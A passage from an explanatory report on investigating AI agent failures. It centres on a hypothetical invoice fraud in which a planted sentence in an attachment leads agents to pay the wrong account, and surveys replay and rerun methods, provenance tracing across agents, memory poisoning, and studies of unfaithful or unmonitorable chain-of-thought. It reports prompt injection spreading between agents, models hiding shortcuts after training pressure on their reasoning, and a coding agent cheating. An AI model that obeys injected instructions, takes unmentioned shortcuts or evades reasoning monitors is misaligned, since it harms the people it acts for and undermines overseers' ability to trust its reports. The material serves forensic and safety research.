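*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), a study of how agents manage their context, advises against restarting the whole task with the change in place. Restarting is simpler, but the new run may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem on 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems. Even with the model's temperature set to 0, which is supposed to make its output as predictable as possible, starting over reproduced the same failure in only 68% of attempts.

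Their tool, SymTrace, restarts the system but intercepts each request to a model or tool and returns the recorded answer. From the chosen step onward, it lets requests run live. This raised the figure to 81%. The gain over rerunning from the start was about 10 percentage points when SymTrace could reuse only two or three recorded events, and 26 points when it could reuse nine or more.

A single successful rerun is weak evidence. Luan and colleagues also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. A failed run can also succeed by chance when restarted. In one failed run, the task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. Restarting the system without any edits produced the accepted answer, 30%, although the system still had no weather records and acknowledged relying on general patterns. If someone had edited a step before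 that restart, the edit would have appeared to fix the failure.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, account for luck by also rerunning the agent with its original action, as a placebo. They collected 62 failed runs from a simulated back office for an online shop. When they restored runs to a random step and had the agent repeat its original action, it succeeded 27.7% of the time. They therefore score a corrected action by its success rate minus the original action's rate at the same step. By this measure, corrections from the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51 percentage points.

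Correcting a step can repair a run even if the failure began at a different step. In an example from Canale and Soulis, an agent skips reading the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the refund would repair the run.

### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's toolkit, Causal Agent Replay, can make five kinds of change at a step:

- draw the action again from the same model, with nothing else altered
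- force a particular action
- replace the result of a tool call
- edit the history the model sees
- switch to another model from that step onward

In the payment case, forcing an action could put a properly sourced summary in place of the one the sub-agent wrote at step 4.

The toolkit then runs the agent forward a set number of times and scores each run from 0 to 1, using a function the investigator supplies. Shah recommends a fixed rule for scoring because a model's judgement adds its own errors. In this case, the rule could check whether the money went to the wrong account. The toolkit then reports the rate of bad outcomes with a confidence interval.

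The toolkit picks as decisive the latest step at which redrawing still detectably changes the outcome. It picks the latest because redrawing a step also redraws everything after it. For example, if the main agent delegates again at step 2, the sub-agent gets another chance to flag the new account at step 4, so step 2 appears to matter even if the delegation made no difference.

The word "detectably" makes the answer depend on the number of reruns. Suppose choosing again at step 5 would turn one failed run in ten into a success. Twenty reruns would probably be too few to detect this, so the toolkit would select an earlier step. Several hundred would be enough for it to select step 5 or a later one.

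Redrawing one step at a time also gives misleading totals when a failure requires two mistakes together. Correcting either mistake prevents the failure, so each looks fully responsible, and their effects add up to about twice the harm. For such cases, the toolkit estimates Shapley values by keeping the original actions for various combinations of steps and redrawing the rest.

Shah tested these methods on two artificial models with known answers. In a three-step chain where the middle step decided the outcome, the toolkit identified the middle step. In the other model, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. The toolkit assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to those steps and about zero to the remaining step, for a total of 0.909 against an exact value of 0.91. The arithmetic evidently works when the structure is simple and known, but Shah reports no accuracy figures for the much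 more complex case of a real agent with a long context and a dozen tools.

### CausalFlow

*CausalFlow* corrects the steps of a failed run instead of sampling them again. A language model writes three slightly edited versions of each step. The system substitutes each version and works out what would follow. The step scores 1 if any version turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. If several succeed, the system keeps the one closest to the original wording.

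The tests covered four sets of tasks:

| Benchmark | Task | Failed runs | Repaired | Check on the corrected run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 330 | 173 (52.4%) | A model predicted the outcome |
| MBPP | Short Python programs | 488 | 201 (41.2%) | Software ran the program's tests |
| SealQA Hard | Questions needing web search | 146 | 32 (21.9%) | A model graded the predicted result |
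| MedBrowseComp | Medical questions needing web search | 335 | 149 (44.5%) | A model graded the predicted result |

The total is 555 repairs of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%, but as the last column shows, only the programming tasks clearly involved running the corrected version. For the other tasks, the "rerun" was largely a model's forecast. A manual check of 30 repairs from each of the two web benchmarks suggested that the true rates were nearer 20% and 38%. The programming figures are inconsistent, since 523 passes and 488 failures add up to 1,011 tasks, not the 947 in the table of results.

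The model that wrote the corrections was also given the right answer and told not to use it directly. Without it, the share of successful corrections on SealQA Hard fell from 63% to 41%. An investigator of the payment case would know the supplier's real account number, but many harmful actions have no single right answer to give the model.

The scoring rule is a more basic problem for forensic use because it doesn't account for luck. If the later steps involve chance and a run succeeds 20% of the time after an irrelevant edit, then with three attempts the edited step would get a score of 1 about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). A repair may also succeed without locating any mistake. On the programming tasks, a rival method in which the model criticises and rewrites its whole answer repaired 80% of the failures.

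A score of 1 therefore means a better action at that step could have made the run succeed. In the payment case this is probably true of steps 4, 5 and 6, since the agents could have named the source, questioned the change, or checked with the supplier before paying. *CausalFlow* edits the agent's reasoning and tool calls, so it would never rerun the case with a clean attachment.

### DoVer

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with an explanation of the failure and tests whether it leads to a repair. A model divides the log into attempts, each with a plan and the steps that carry it out. For each attempt, the model proposes one mistake and turns it into an edit to either the plan or an instruction from the agent that directs the others. DoVer then restores a checkpoint from before the edited message and continues the run three times with the edit.

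The explanation is validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. If fewer succeed but the agents followed the edit in at least two runs, the explanation is partially validated if they made substantial progress and refuted if they did not. All other cases are inconclusive.

In one refuted case, the model had blamed a web-browsing agent for failing to find a file. The edit was an instruction to open the file, which the agent had already opened. The agent opened it again, and the task still failed.

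Edited attempts succeeded 17.6% of the time on tasks from the Who&When dataset, 27.5% on an easier set of questions, and 49.0% on mathematics problems in a different agent system. Between 29% and 67% of the explanations for the web tasks remained inconclusive, often because an agent could not carry out the edit. After Ma and colleagues gave the browsing agent better PDF handling and a command to scroll to the bottom of a page, edits solved three of the inconclusive cases.

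The inconclusive category is worth copying in an investigation, because when an agent ignores a corrected instruction, its failure is little evidence of whether the original instruction was at fault. "Refuted" is perhaps too strong a word, because a different correction at the same step might have worked. DoVer also doesn't include unchanged reruns for comparison, so some of its validated explanations may rest on reruns that succeeded by chance.

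### Forty reruns of the payment case

Suppose the investigator suspects the planted sentence. They restore the state just before step 4, when the sub-agent has opened the attachment but has not written its summary. The payee record goes back to the supplier's old account, and a simulated bank replaces the real one. They run the agents 20 times with the attachment as it arrived and 20 times with the planted sentence removed. The results are invented:

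| Attachment | Reruns | Wrong account paid | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the planted sentence | 20 | 17 | 0.85 |
| Without it | 20 | 1 | 0.05 |

The estimated effect is the difference between the rates, and its standard error measures how much that difference would typically vary if someone repeated the whole experiment:

difference = 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80

standard error = √(0.85 × 0.15 / 20 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 20) ≈ 0.094

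95% interval = 0.80 ± 1.96 × 0.094, or about 0.62 to 0.98

This interval is crude because it assumes that the difference follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation with 20 runs in each set. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the same approach on simulated data for a single rate. Even with 100 observations, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The approximation is especially poor for rates near 0 or 1. If all 20 runs with the sentence had gone wrong and none of the 20 without it, the formula would give a standard error of zero, wrongly implying that the difference was known exactly.

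Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 1 and still has width when the observed rate is 0 or 1. For a difference between two rates, the CBU statistics Wiki reports that Robert Newcombe compared eleven methods and favoured one based on Wilson intervals. The routine *Newcombe hybrid score CI 2x2* combines a Wilson interval for each rate. For the payment case, this method gives an interval of about 0.52 to 0.91. The sentence still has a large effect, but the lower limit is 0.10 lower than the simple formula gives.

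Twenty runs in each set are enough here only because the effect is large. Suppose the investigator next tests an instruction to name the source of every fact, and wrong payments fall from 17 in 20 runs to 13 in 20. The difference is 0.20, with a simple 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.46, so the instruction might have no effect. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many runs.

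The reruns are strong evidence that the sentence makes this agent, in this restored state, much more likely to pay the wrong account. They are weaker evidence about the original run. If the sentence never prevents a wrong payment, and the original run was typical of the reruns, then about 1 in 17 wrong payments made with the sentence present would have happened anyway (0.05 / 0.85). The chance that the original payment depended on the sentence is then about 94%. This figure depends on both assumptions and ignores the sampling error in both rates.

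The investigator should also check where the one wrong payment made without the sentence went. If it went to one of the supplier's old accounts, it was a different failure, and none of the 20 reruns without the sentence paid the fraudster's account. The reruns also don't show that the sentence was the only cause.

### Getting the same model back

A company may have updated or retired the model by the time anyone investigates. Canale and Soulis point out that hosted models change over time, while anyone can keep a fixed copy of an open-weight model. An investigator cannot recreate an old version of a hosted model and would have to ask the provider for access to it. Rerunning the agent on a successor shows how the successor behaves, which may differ from how the original did. Outside investigators of the July 2026 intrusion could not query the model involved, so they could not rerun the agent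 on it.

The same hosted version may also answer differently when asked again. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) sent identical requests with identical random seeds to a model hosted by another company. None of the four pairs of answers they could compare matched, while all 34 calls matched on a system they controlled. An experiment that compares rates can still work despite this variation, because it only requires the restored agent to have the same odds as the original one, but the variation rules out claims that depend on reproducing the original run word for word.

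### Restoring the world around it

Tools can change as well. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, Wikipedia answered the original request but rejected the same request on replay with an error code. Recorded answers solve this up to the changed step. After that, the agent may make a new request that has no recorded answer. A saved copy of the mailbox or database helps because the agent can make new requests against the old data.

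A saved state can easily be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools fail at random, with a fixed program acting in place of a model. They restored five copies of each state, which had identical digital fingerprints and behaved identically. But the copies diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool failed. Restoring that position removed every difference.

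Comparing the copies with each other would not have revealed this, and neither would comparing final results, which never changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to report how closely an unedited, restored run matches the live one. They found no such measurement in the papers on Causal Agent Replay, CausalFlow or DoVer. An investigator often has only one original run to compare with, but can at least check whether unedited reruns produce the recorded failure reasonably often. If none of 20 did, the restored state would probably be missing something important.

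Some actions are too dangerous to repeat, so nobody should rerun the payment case with a working bank login. Shah excludes tools with real side effects from scope. The investigator can block outside access and stop each run when the agent issues the payment order, since the order is the outcome of interest. If the harm develops over several further steps, the investigator needs simulated tools, which may behave differently from the real ones. For example, a simulated bank that accepts every account would omit any warning the real bank gives about a mismatched name. The investigator can look for such differences by sending the simulation the calls from the original log and comparing its responses with the recorded ones.

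### Edits that create situations the agent would never meet

An edit can change more than the investigator intended. Deleting only the planted sentence might leave a letter that mentions new bank details without giving them, and the agent might react to the omission. Replacing the whole letter with an ordinary invoice from the same supplier would be better. An edit can also conflict with the rest of the agent's environment. If the investigator restores the state after step 5 and removes the false number from the summary, the payee record will still contain that number, which could not have happened if the summary had never included it.

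Edits to text the model wrote itself need particular care. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the written reasoning of models that had resorted to blackmail or whistleblowing in test scenarios. Sentences written by hand or copied from other runs had almost no effect. When the researchers instead drew many continuations from the model and chose ones with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger and in some cases eliminated the behaviour.

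The same approach would work for the summary at step 4. The investigator could have the sub-agent write it many times, pick versions that name the attachment as the source, and continue the run from those. Macar and colleagues also found that a removed idea often reappears later in the reasoning, so a small effect may mean only that the model restored what the investigator took out. The investigator can check for this by searching the reruns for the deleted content before concluding that it did not matter.

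### Causes that interact

Canale and Soulis studied 62 failures, including five that no model could repair with a single action. Some failures may therefore combine several independent mistakes. Reruns that change one thing at a time also share the weakness of single-passage ablation in the example of the fraudster's second email.

The remedy is to test combinations. With the attachment and the email both under suspicion, the investigator needs four sets of reruns. The results might look like this, again with invented numbers:

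| Planted sentence | Second email | Rate of wrong payments |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 0.85 |
| Present | Removed | 0.80 |
| Removed | Present | 0.80 |
| Removed | Removed | 0.05 |

Removing both messages prevents nearly all the wrong payments, but removing only one hardly helps. At 20 runs per row, the four rows take 80 reruns. Each further suspect doubles the number of rows, so five suspects would take 640 reruns. Testing only a sample of the combinations takes fewer reruns, but when the transcript already shows two messages with the same account number, it makes more sense to test that pair first.

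## How is a cause followed from one agent to another?

The reruns in the payment case started just before step 4, where the mail sub-agent writes its summary. The main agent gets all its information about the attachment from that summary, so its log contains a list of invoices from a trusted sub-agent and no sign that an outsider supplied one of the account numbers. An investigator with only that log could trace the number to the sub-agent and no further.

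### What a handoff removes

In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) measured this kind of loss in two coding products, Claude Code and Codex. They planted forged records in a store of files about fictional events and asked 180 questions about them. Each forgery was older than the record it claimed to correct and lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. In one Claude Code test, Claude Opus 5 noticed that the forgery gave no origin in all 180 runs when it read the files itself, and it accepted the false claim once. When it delegated the reading to a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Haiku's summary mentioned the problem in only 96 runs, and Opus 5 gave the false answer in 75.

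Of the 84 summaries without the warning, 54 led to a false answer, compared with 21 of the 96 that included it. The missing warning probably mattered, but the researchers did not control what the sub-agent left out, and there was no clear difference with another forgery. When the sub-agent was also Opus 5, there were no false answers. An investigator should therefore find out which model read the source, as well as which model acted.

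How a message arrives also affects whether an agent accepts it. The main agents accepted the same forged report 85% of the time when it came as a sub-agent's result, but 46% of the time when it came as a message from a fellow agent. In a simulated chain, one agent passed a false conclusion to a second agent. The second agent repeated the error in 751 of 757 runs when it received only the conclusion, but made no errors in 780 runs when it also received the source.

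Warnings can disappear without any attacker. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, gave language models notes in which a claim of authorisation was labelled "unverified". When models summarised the notes, they omitted that status in 10–13% of cases. When models compressed the notes for storage in memory, they omitted it in 36–90% of cases, depending on the model. The models in the memory test had at most 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

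A single agent can lose the origin of a statement in the same way when its scaffolding summarises a long context. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) tested the summarising code of nine coding agents. In the five that first turn the conversation into plain text, text planted by an outsider appeared in the summary as the user's instruction in 87–100% of tests. This never happened in the four that keep each message's sender in a separate field. An investigator can check for this error by comparing every instruction the summary attributes to the user with the user's recorded messages. An automated version of this check caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly flagged 2% of the legitimate content.

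### Rebuilding the link at step 4

The wording of a claim cannot reveal a source that an earlier step discarded, as *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes, so the investigator has to go back to the records on both sides of the handoff. In the payment case, they might contain the following (the identifiers are invented):

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Main agent, step 2 | Call D-17 to the mail sub-agent: "collect the invoices" |
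| Sub-agent, step 3 | Run started by D-17; attachment with a new account ending in 4471 |
| Sub-agent, step 4 | Summary returned for D-17, with the account ending in 4471 and no source |
| Main agent, step 5 | Result of D-17 in the context; payee changed to the account ending in 4471 |

The identifier shows that the main agent received this summary, and the account number connects the summary to the attachment. The investigator must also search the rest of the sub-agent's context, including any memory notes, for the account number. If it appears only in the attachment, the link is about as strong as logs alone can make it.

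Without identifiers, the investigator has to match messages by content and timing. As with tracing inside a single agent, this works better for an account number than for a reworded statement. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, suggest splitting every logged message into single claims and linking each claim to the earlier ones that support or contradict it. An auditor can then look for the earliest message that contains the false claim. *AgentTrails* (2026) also rebuilds dependencies from chronological logs, but acknowledges that no benchmark with known answers exists for judging the result.

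### Searching the graph backwards

Investigators of ordinary intrusions already use graphs of this kind. According to *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), the nodes are processes, files, network connections and users, and an investigator can search backwards from an alert to find the root cause or forwards to find other effects. For agents, the nodes are the agents at each step, their messages, memory items, outside documents and actions. The provenance survey by Wang and colleagues defines nine kinds of relation between nodes, but three are enough here:

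- "wrote" links an agent to a message, note or record it produced
- "read" links an item to an agent that had it in its context
- "acted on" links an item to an action that depended on it

The search in the payment case goes like this:

1. The payment at step 6 used the account number in the payee record, so the record has an "acted on" edge to the payment.
2. The main agent wrote that number into the record at step 5. Of everything it had read, only the summary contained the number.
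3. The sub-agent wrote the summary at step 4. It had read several emails, but only the attachment contained the number.
4. No agent wrote the attachment, so the search leaves the agents' records and continues with the mail server.

Investigators would then search forward from the attachment to check whether the sub-agent had sent the number to anyone else or saved it in memory, and whether any other payment had used the altered record.

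A log of model requests can show that an agent read something, but an "acted on" edge needs further evidence, such as a copied detail, an ablation or a set of reruns. Treating everything an agent read as a cause would quickly make the search useless, a problem *Minos* (2026) calls dependency explosion. If every step had 20 items in its context, each written by a different step with 20 items of its own, there would be 400 possible sources one step back and 8,000 two steps back.

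Agents also ignore much of what they read. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) followed malicious instructions through the memories of 24 agent configurations. On average, agents recalled the instruction in 76.1% of cases, but it influenced their decisions in only 53.7%. The gap was larger in *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which tested five memory systems. When later sessions retrieved the planted text, agents carried out its instructions about 24% of the time with four of the systems and 14% with the fifth. After the researchers refined the text, these rates rose to 29–64%.

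Xie and colleagues offer a useful test for the stronger edge. An agent has adopted a claim if its output asserts the claim, or if its conclusion or action would no longer hold without it. Mentioning the claim to reject it does not count as adoption. If the main agent had written "the summary gives a new account, but I will use the old one", a search for the account number would find a match, but the summary would not have caused a payment to the new account.

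### Turning flat logs into causal graphs

Drawing such a graph by hand is slow, and most logs are just lists of messages. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, use a language model to do the work. Their method, CHIEF, has five stages:

1. It divides the run into subtasks and sorts each agent's text into what the agent observed, thought, did and obtained.
2. It draws edges between subtasks, between agents, and between steps where one used another's output.
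3. It writes down what a correct result for each subtask should look like.
4. It works backwards from the last subtask, looking for results that fall short. Within those subtasks it checks the agents, and then their individual steps.
5. It blames a step that turned sound input into a faulty result. If the input was already faulty, it follows the edges further back. It disregards errors that a later step corrected.

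CHIEF also has a rule for agents that get stuck in a loop. It blames the planning agent if that agent kept giving the same order despite repeated errors, and blames the agent carrying out the orders if the planning agent had tried new approaches.

Without access to the correct answer, CHIEF found the exact decisive step in 45.6% of the short logs and 29.3% of the long ones on the Who&When benchmark. In the same study, a model that read the whole log at once found it in 15.9% and 5.2%. The graph alone accounts for only part of the gain. In a version of the test that supplied the correct answer, the graph without the later stages scored 24.6% on the short logs, and the full method scored 52.0%. On the long logs, using the graph alone lowered the model's accuracy at naming the responsible agent from 50.0% to 37.9%.

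The advantage seems to disappear with a stronger model. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) ran CHIEF's code with Claude Opus 5 and got 45.2% on the short logs and 19.0% on the long ones. Without CHIEF, Opus 5 scored 46.4% and 22.4% just by reading the logs.

Their own method did better, at 55.2% on short logs and 29.3% on long ones. It draws an edge only when a later part of the run reused earlier work in a way connected to the failure, and it moves the blame back along an edge only if it can confirm from the original log that the error came that way. It got 11 more of the 125 short logs right than plain reading did, and 4 more of the 58 long ones, which is a promising but not large improvement.

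That check against the log is worth copying, because a model can output an edge that the log doesn't support. The edges in these studies are also partly guesswork, because Who&When's logs lack the agents' inputs. In the trained model ASCon, Jiang and colleagues connect each step to the next, so those edges show order, not cause.

CHIEF might still miss the fraud in the payment case. If a model is asked what a correct result for "collect the invoices" looks like, it could easily describe a list of suppliers, amounts and account numbers, and the sub-agent's summary would match that description.

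### When several agents repeat the same claim

Tracing gets harder once a claim has spread. Xie and colleagues planted one false claim in the first agent's instructions in each of six multi-agent frameworks, and in five of them every agent eventually adopted it. In two frameworks with a central supervisor, the infection rate was 100% when the claim started with the supervisor, but only 9.7% and 15.9% when it started with a worker. If every agent in a system with a central supervisor has adopted the same false claim, the supervisor's messages are a good place to start looking for the source.

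Injected instructions can also travel between agents, even when no agent invents a falsehood. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that, in a six-agent test system, 31% of attacks through messages between agents succeeded, as did 28% of attacks that spread through the coordinating agent.

Xie and colleagues model the spread by assuming that each colleague who repeats the claim has an independent chance β of convincing an agent in a given round. With k such colleagues, the chance that the agent adopts the claim is:

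P(adopts) = 1 − (1 − β)^k

For systems without a central agent, the fitted value of β was 0.37. This means that one colleague convinces the agent 37% of the time, two do so 60% of the time, and three 75%. Removing one of three messages therefore lowers the chance only from 75% to 60%, so the investigator should test them together, like the fraudster's two messages. A claim repeated by three agents is no better supported than a claim made by one if all three got it from the same attachment.

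### Memory that carries a cause into later sessions

If the sub-agent had saved the new account number as a note, another agent could have used it to make the payment in May, weeks after the attachment arrived. As in the two-phase attacks described earlier, the May run would contain no reference to the attachment.

Chen and colleagues give an example similar to the payment case. A supplier's PDF contains a payment instruction valid only until June 30. The agent saves the instruction in a note without the expiry date, and on July 13 it uses the note to send a payment to an obsolete account. The note looks like a standing preference, and an investigator would find the missing date only in the original PDF.

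Agents may also write new notes, or descendants, based on old ones. Yang and colleagues planted text in one tool result and compared copies of the memory from before and after that session to separate the original entries from their descendants. In A-MEM, a system of linked notes, 60% of the retrievals that contained planted text returned only original entries, 8% returned only descendants, and 32% returned both. An investigator who finds a descendant will see a note written by the company's own agent. The investigator then has to find the session in which the agent wrote it, check what the agent had read in that session, and repeat this until they reach the original entry.

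Finding the planted text in memory does not prove that a later run read it. Yang and colleagues found that in one run, a system called Graphiti had stored the text word for word, but its search returned only derived facts that omitted it. The investigator therefore needs a record of what each search returned. They also need a copy of the memory from before anyone cleans it, because cleaning can remove harmless memories along with malicious content. When Chen and colleagues asked agents to repair poisoned memories, the agents removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86.3% of cases, but they did so while keeping every required harmless memory in only 56.1%.

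### Files and services that nobody planned as channels

Agents can influence one another without exchanging messages. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes shared memory and document collections among the routes by which errors spread, and Wang and Mannby note that their attack needs only the ability to write a file where an agent will read it. The payee record is one such route. If a different agent pays the same supplier a week later, it will use the false account number even though it never received the attachment, the summary or any message from the first agent. The message board that agents used in the July 2026 intrusion, which a later section covers, is another such route.

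Because there is no handoff identifier to follow here, the investigator has to list the places that one agent could write to and the other could read from, then use version histories to work out what each file or record contained when the second agent opened it. Many systems log changes but not reads, so the second agent's tool results may be the only evidence that it received the altered version.

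### Several agents behind one login

If both agents in the payment case used the purchasing manager's login, the accounting system would record the payee change under the manager's name and could not show whether the manager, the main agent or the sub-agent had made it. The investigator could compare the times and arguments of the agents' tool calls with the accounting entries, but might not be able to tell apart similar changes that the two agents made at the same time.

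A delegation record would prevent this by showing that the manager authorised the main agent to pay invoices, and that the main agent authorised the sub-agent to read mail. *Causality Laundering* (2026) suggests delegation tokens whose permissions can only become narrower as the tokens pass between agents. With such a token, the sub-agent could not have changed the payee record, so the investigator could rule it out for step 5. The investigator would still not know why the main agent made the change.

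### Identifiers that cross organisations

If an outside vendor ran the mail sub-agent, a shared trace identifier could link the main agent's request to the vendor's run, provided the vendor's software kept the identifier. The two organisations could then find their records of the same job without comparing thousands of messages.

The identifier would not preserve the contents of the attachment, the origin of the account number or the reason the sub-agent trusted it, so the vendor's records have to include them. A separate field could record where each instruction came from, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that such a field depends on the agent's software labelling the origin accurately, and that an injection could compromise that software.

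An identifier does not establish the order of events either, because the two organisations' clocks may disagree. *Causality Laundering* mentions vector clocks as a possible remedy. Each agent counts the events it knows about at every agent and sends these counts with its messages. Comparing the counts shows whether one event could have influenced another, without relying on the time of day. Two events with no chain of messages between them remain unordered, even if the agents communicated through a shared file that carried no counts.

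Authority is even harder to verify between organisations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that one organisation's policy software does not yet have a standard way to verify the authority of another organisation's agent. The vendor might log that its agent acted for the purchasing manager, but the company would need its own record of that permission to confirm it.

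## Do an agent's reasoning and later explanations show why it acted?

Investigators use logs, ablations and reruns to examine an agent from the outside. Agents also produce text about their own actions, which may seem to explain why they responded to an input as they did.

An agent's written reasoning comes before the action, while a self-explanation comes afterwards, when somebody asks for one. At step 5 of the payment case, the main agent might write, "The summary gives a new account for this supplier, so I need to update the payee record." If the purchasing manager asked on Monday why the bank details had changed, the agent might reply, "I should have verified the new account, and I failed to follow the payment policy." The reply is usually weaker evidence of why the agent acted than the earlier reasoning, even though it sounds more candid.

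### Why an explanation given afterwards is weaker

An agent's written reasoning is in the context when the model produces the tool call, so it can influence the call even if it leaves out other influences. An explanation the agent gives later cannot have influenced the call.

The model explains its actions the same way it produces any other text, by generating a likely continuation of the context, which now ends with the manager's question. It retains nothing between calls, so it has no record of the decision. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) likens the result to confabulation, which means producing plausible but false explanations without intending to deceive.

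The wording of the question also matters. Asking "Why did you break the rule?" presupposes that the agent broke one, so the agent is likely to respond with an admission.

People also give wrong explanations for their own choices. In experiments that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, participants confidently gave reasons that demonstrably had not caused their choices.

When someone asks a model why it acted, the information it can use depends on what is in its context at that point. If the scaffolding has dropped the written reasoning or replaced earlier steps with a summary, the model has to explain an action without the text that preceded it. If someone asks in a new session after an update, one model may be explaining another model's choice. In the payment case, the main agent never saw the attachment, so questioning it could not reveal the planted sentence.

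To check how much an agent's self-explanation adds, an investigator can give the same transcript to a model that took no part in the run and ask it why the agent acted. If the two answers are much the same, the agent's explanation probably adds nothing that a reader couldn't have inferred from the transcript.

### Does written reasoning mention what influenced the answer?

Researchers usually test this with hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one option, such as a remark that a professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced the answer, so the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

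Anthropic's 2025 study used six kinds of hint on questions from two standard tests, MMLU and GPQA. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed account can still be incomplete.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 again, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. The rate also depended on the kind of hint, and models acknowledged only 35.5% of hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer. That is a little worrying for agents, because they constantly build on their own earlier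 steps.

These percentages depend on who or what judges the cases. When Young applied three automated methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to an authority, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

It also matters which text the investigator has. In Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, the comparison is between the written reasoning and the answer shown to the user, across 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong option that the hint suggested:

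| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

An investigator with only the answers would have missed more than half of these cases. With GPT-OSS-120B, none of the 819 answers contained a relevant word, although 93% of the reasoning texts did. These counts come from a keyword search, which could miss paraphrases or include unrelated uses of words such as "source" or "pattern". Some models might also have chosen the wrong option without the hint.

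The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports contradictions in ordinary answers, such as a model answering "yes" to two questions when both answers cannot be true, and giving a supporting argument for each. Models trained to reason at length did better, though not perfectly.

An agent's written reasoning can still give investigators good leads, even when it is a poor record of what caused the agent's actions. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI's researchers had GPT-4o look for cheating by a coding agent. GPT-4o detected cheating much better when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it had only the actions and outputs.

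An agent's reasoning is likely to be more informative about hard steps than easy ones. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) cites evidence that the reasoning text affects the answer more when a problem needs more computation. Copying an account number from a summary needs very little computation, so the main agent might have made the same change at step 5 whatever it wrote beforehand.

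### Can a model control what its reasoning reveals?

Leaving something out is different from hiding it on purpose. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* examined whether models can follow instructions about the form and content of their reasoning. The test set, CoT-Control, has more than 13,000 tasks, each combining an ordinary problem with an instruction such as "reason only in lowercase letters" or "avoid certain words."

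The 13 models mostly failed to control their reasoning as instructed. The frontier models complied in between 0.1% and 15.4% of cases, and they often noted in their reasoning that they were failing but continued anyway. In an example from *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, the conference paper on this work, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided the word "chromosome" when reasoning about genetics only 5% of the time. Compliance fell as models reasoned for longer, and rose slightly when the researchers told them that someone was monitoring their reasoning.

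This makes deliberate concealment a less likely explanation for a gap in the reasoning, but does not rule it out. OpenAI measured how well models obey instructions, and a model pursuing its own goal might behave differently. The results also may not hold for every model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has much stronger control over its reasoning than other models.

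How easy a model is to monitor also depends on the kind of control it has. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found that models better at suppressing content were sometimes harder to monitor, while models better at adding content or changing style were mostly easier to monitor.

### When training changes the reasoning

Training can make a model's reasoning misleading even when the model doesn't deliberately control that reasoning. In October 2026, Google published an estimate of how large this effect can be.

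Cheng quotes the details from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name. Google analysed an existing small run, not part of any production model, in which training put direct pressure on the written reasoning. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the direct pressure caused the change.

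An investigator who searched the reasoning for such terms before and after this training would have concluded that the model had improved, even though it was taking more shortcuts.

Developers can also reward or penalise the reasoning by accident during training. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes several such incidents at Anthropic. It warns that misleading reasoning could lead people to mistake intentional misbehaviour for an accident. Investigators should therefore ask the developer whether training ever rewarded or penalised the reasoning text, because they cannot tell from the transcript alone.

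### Stating the rule and breaking it

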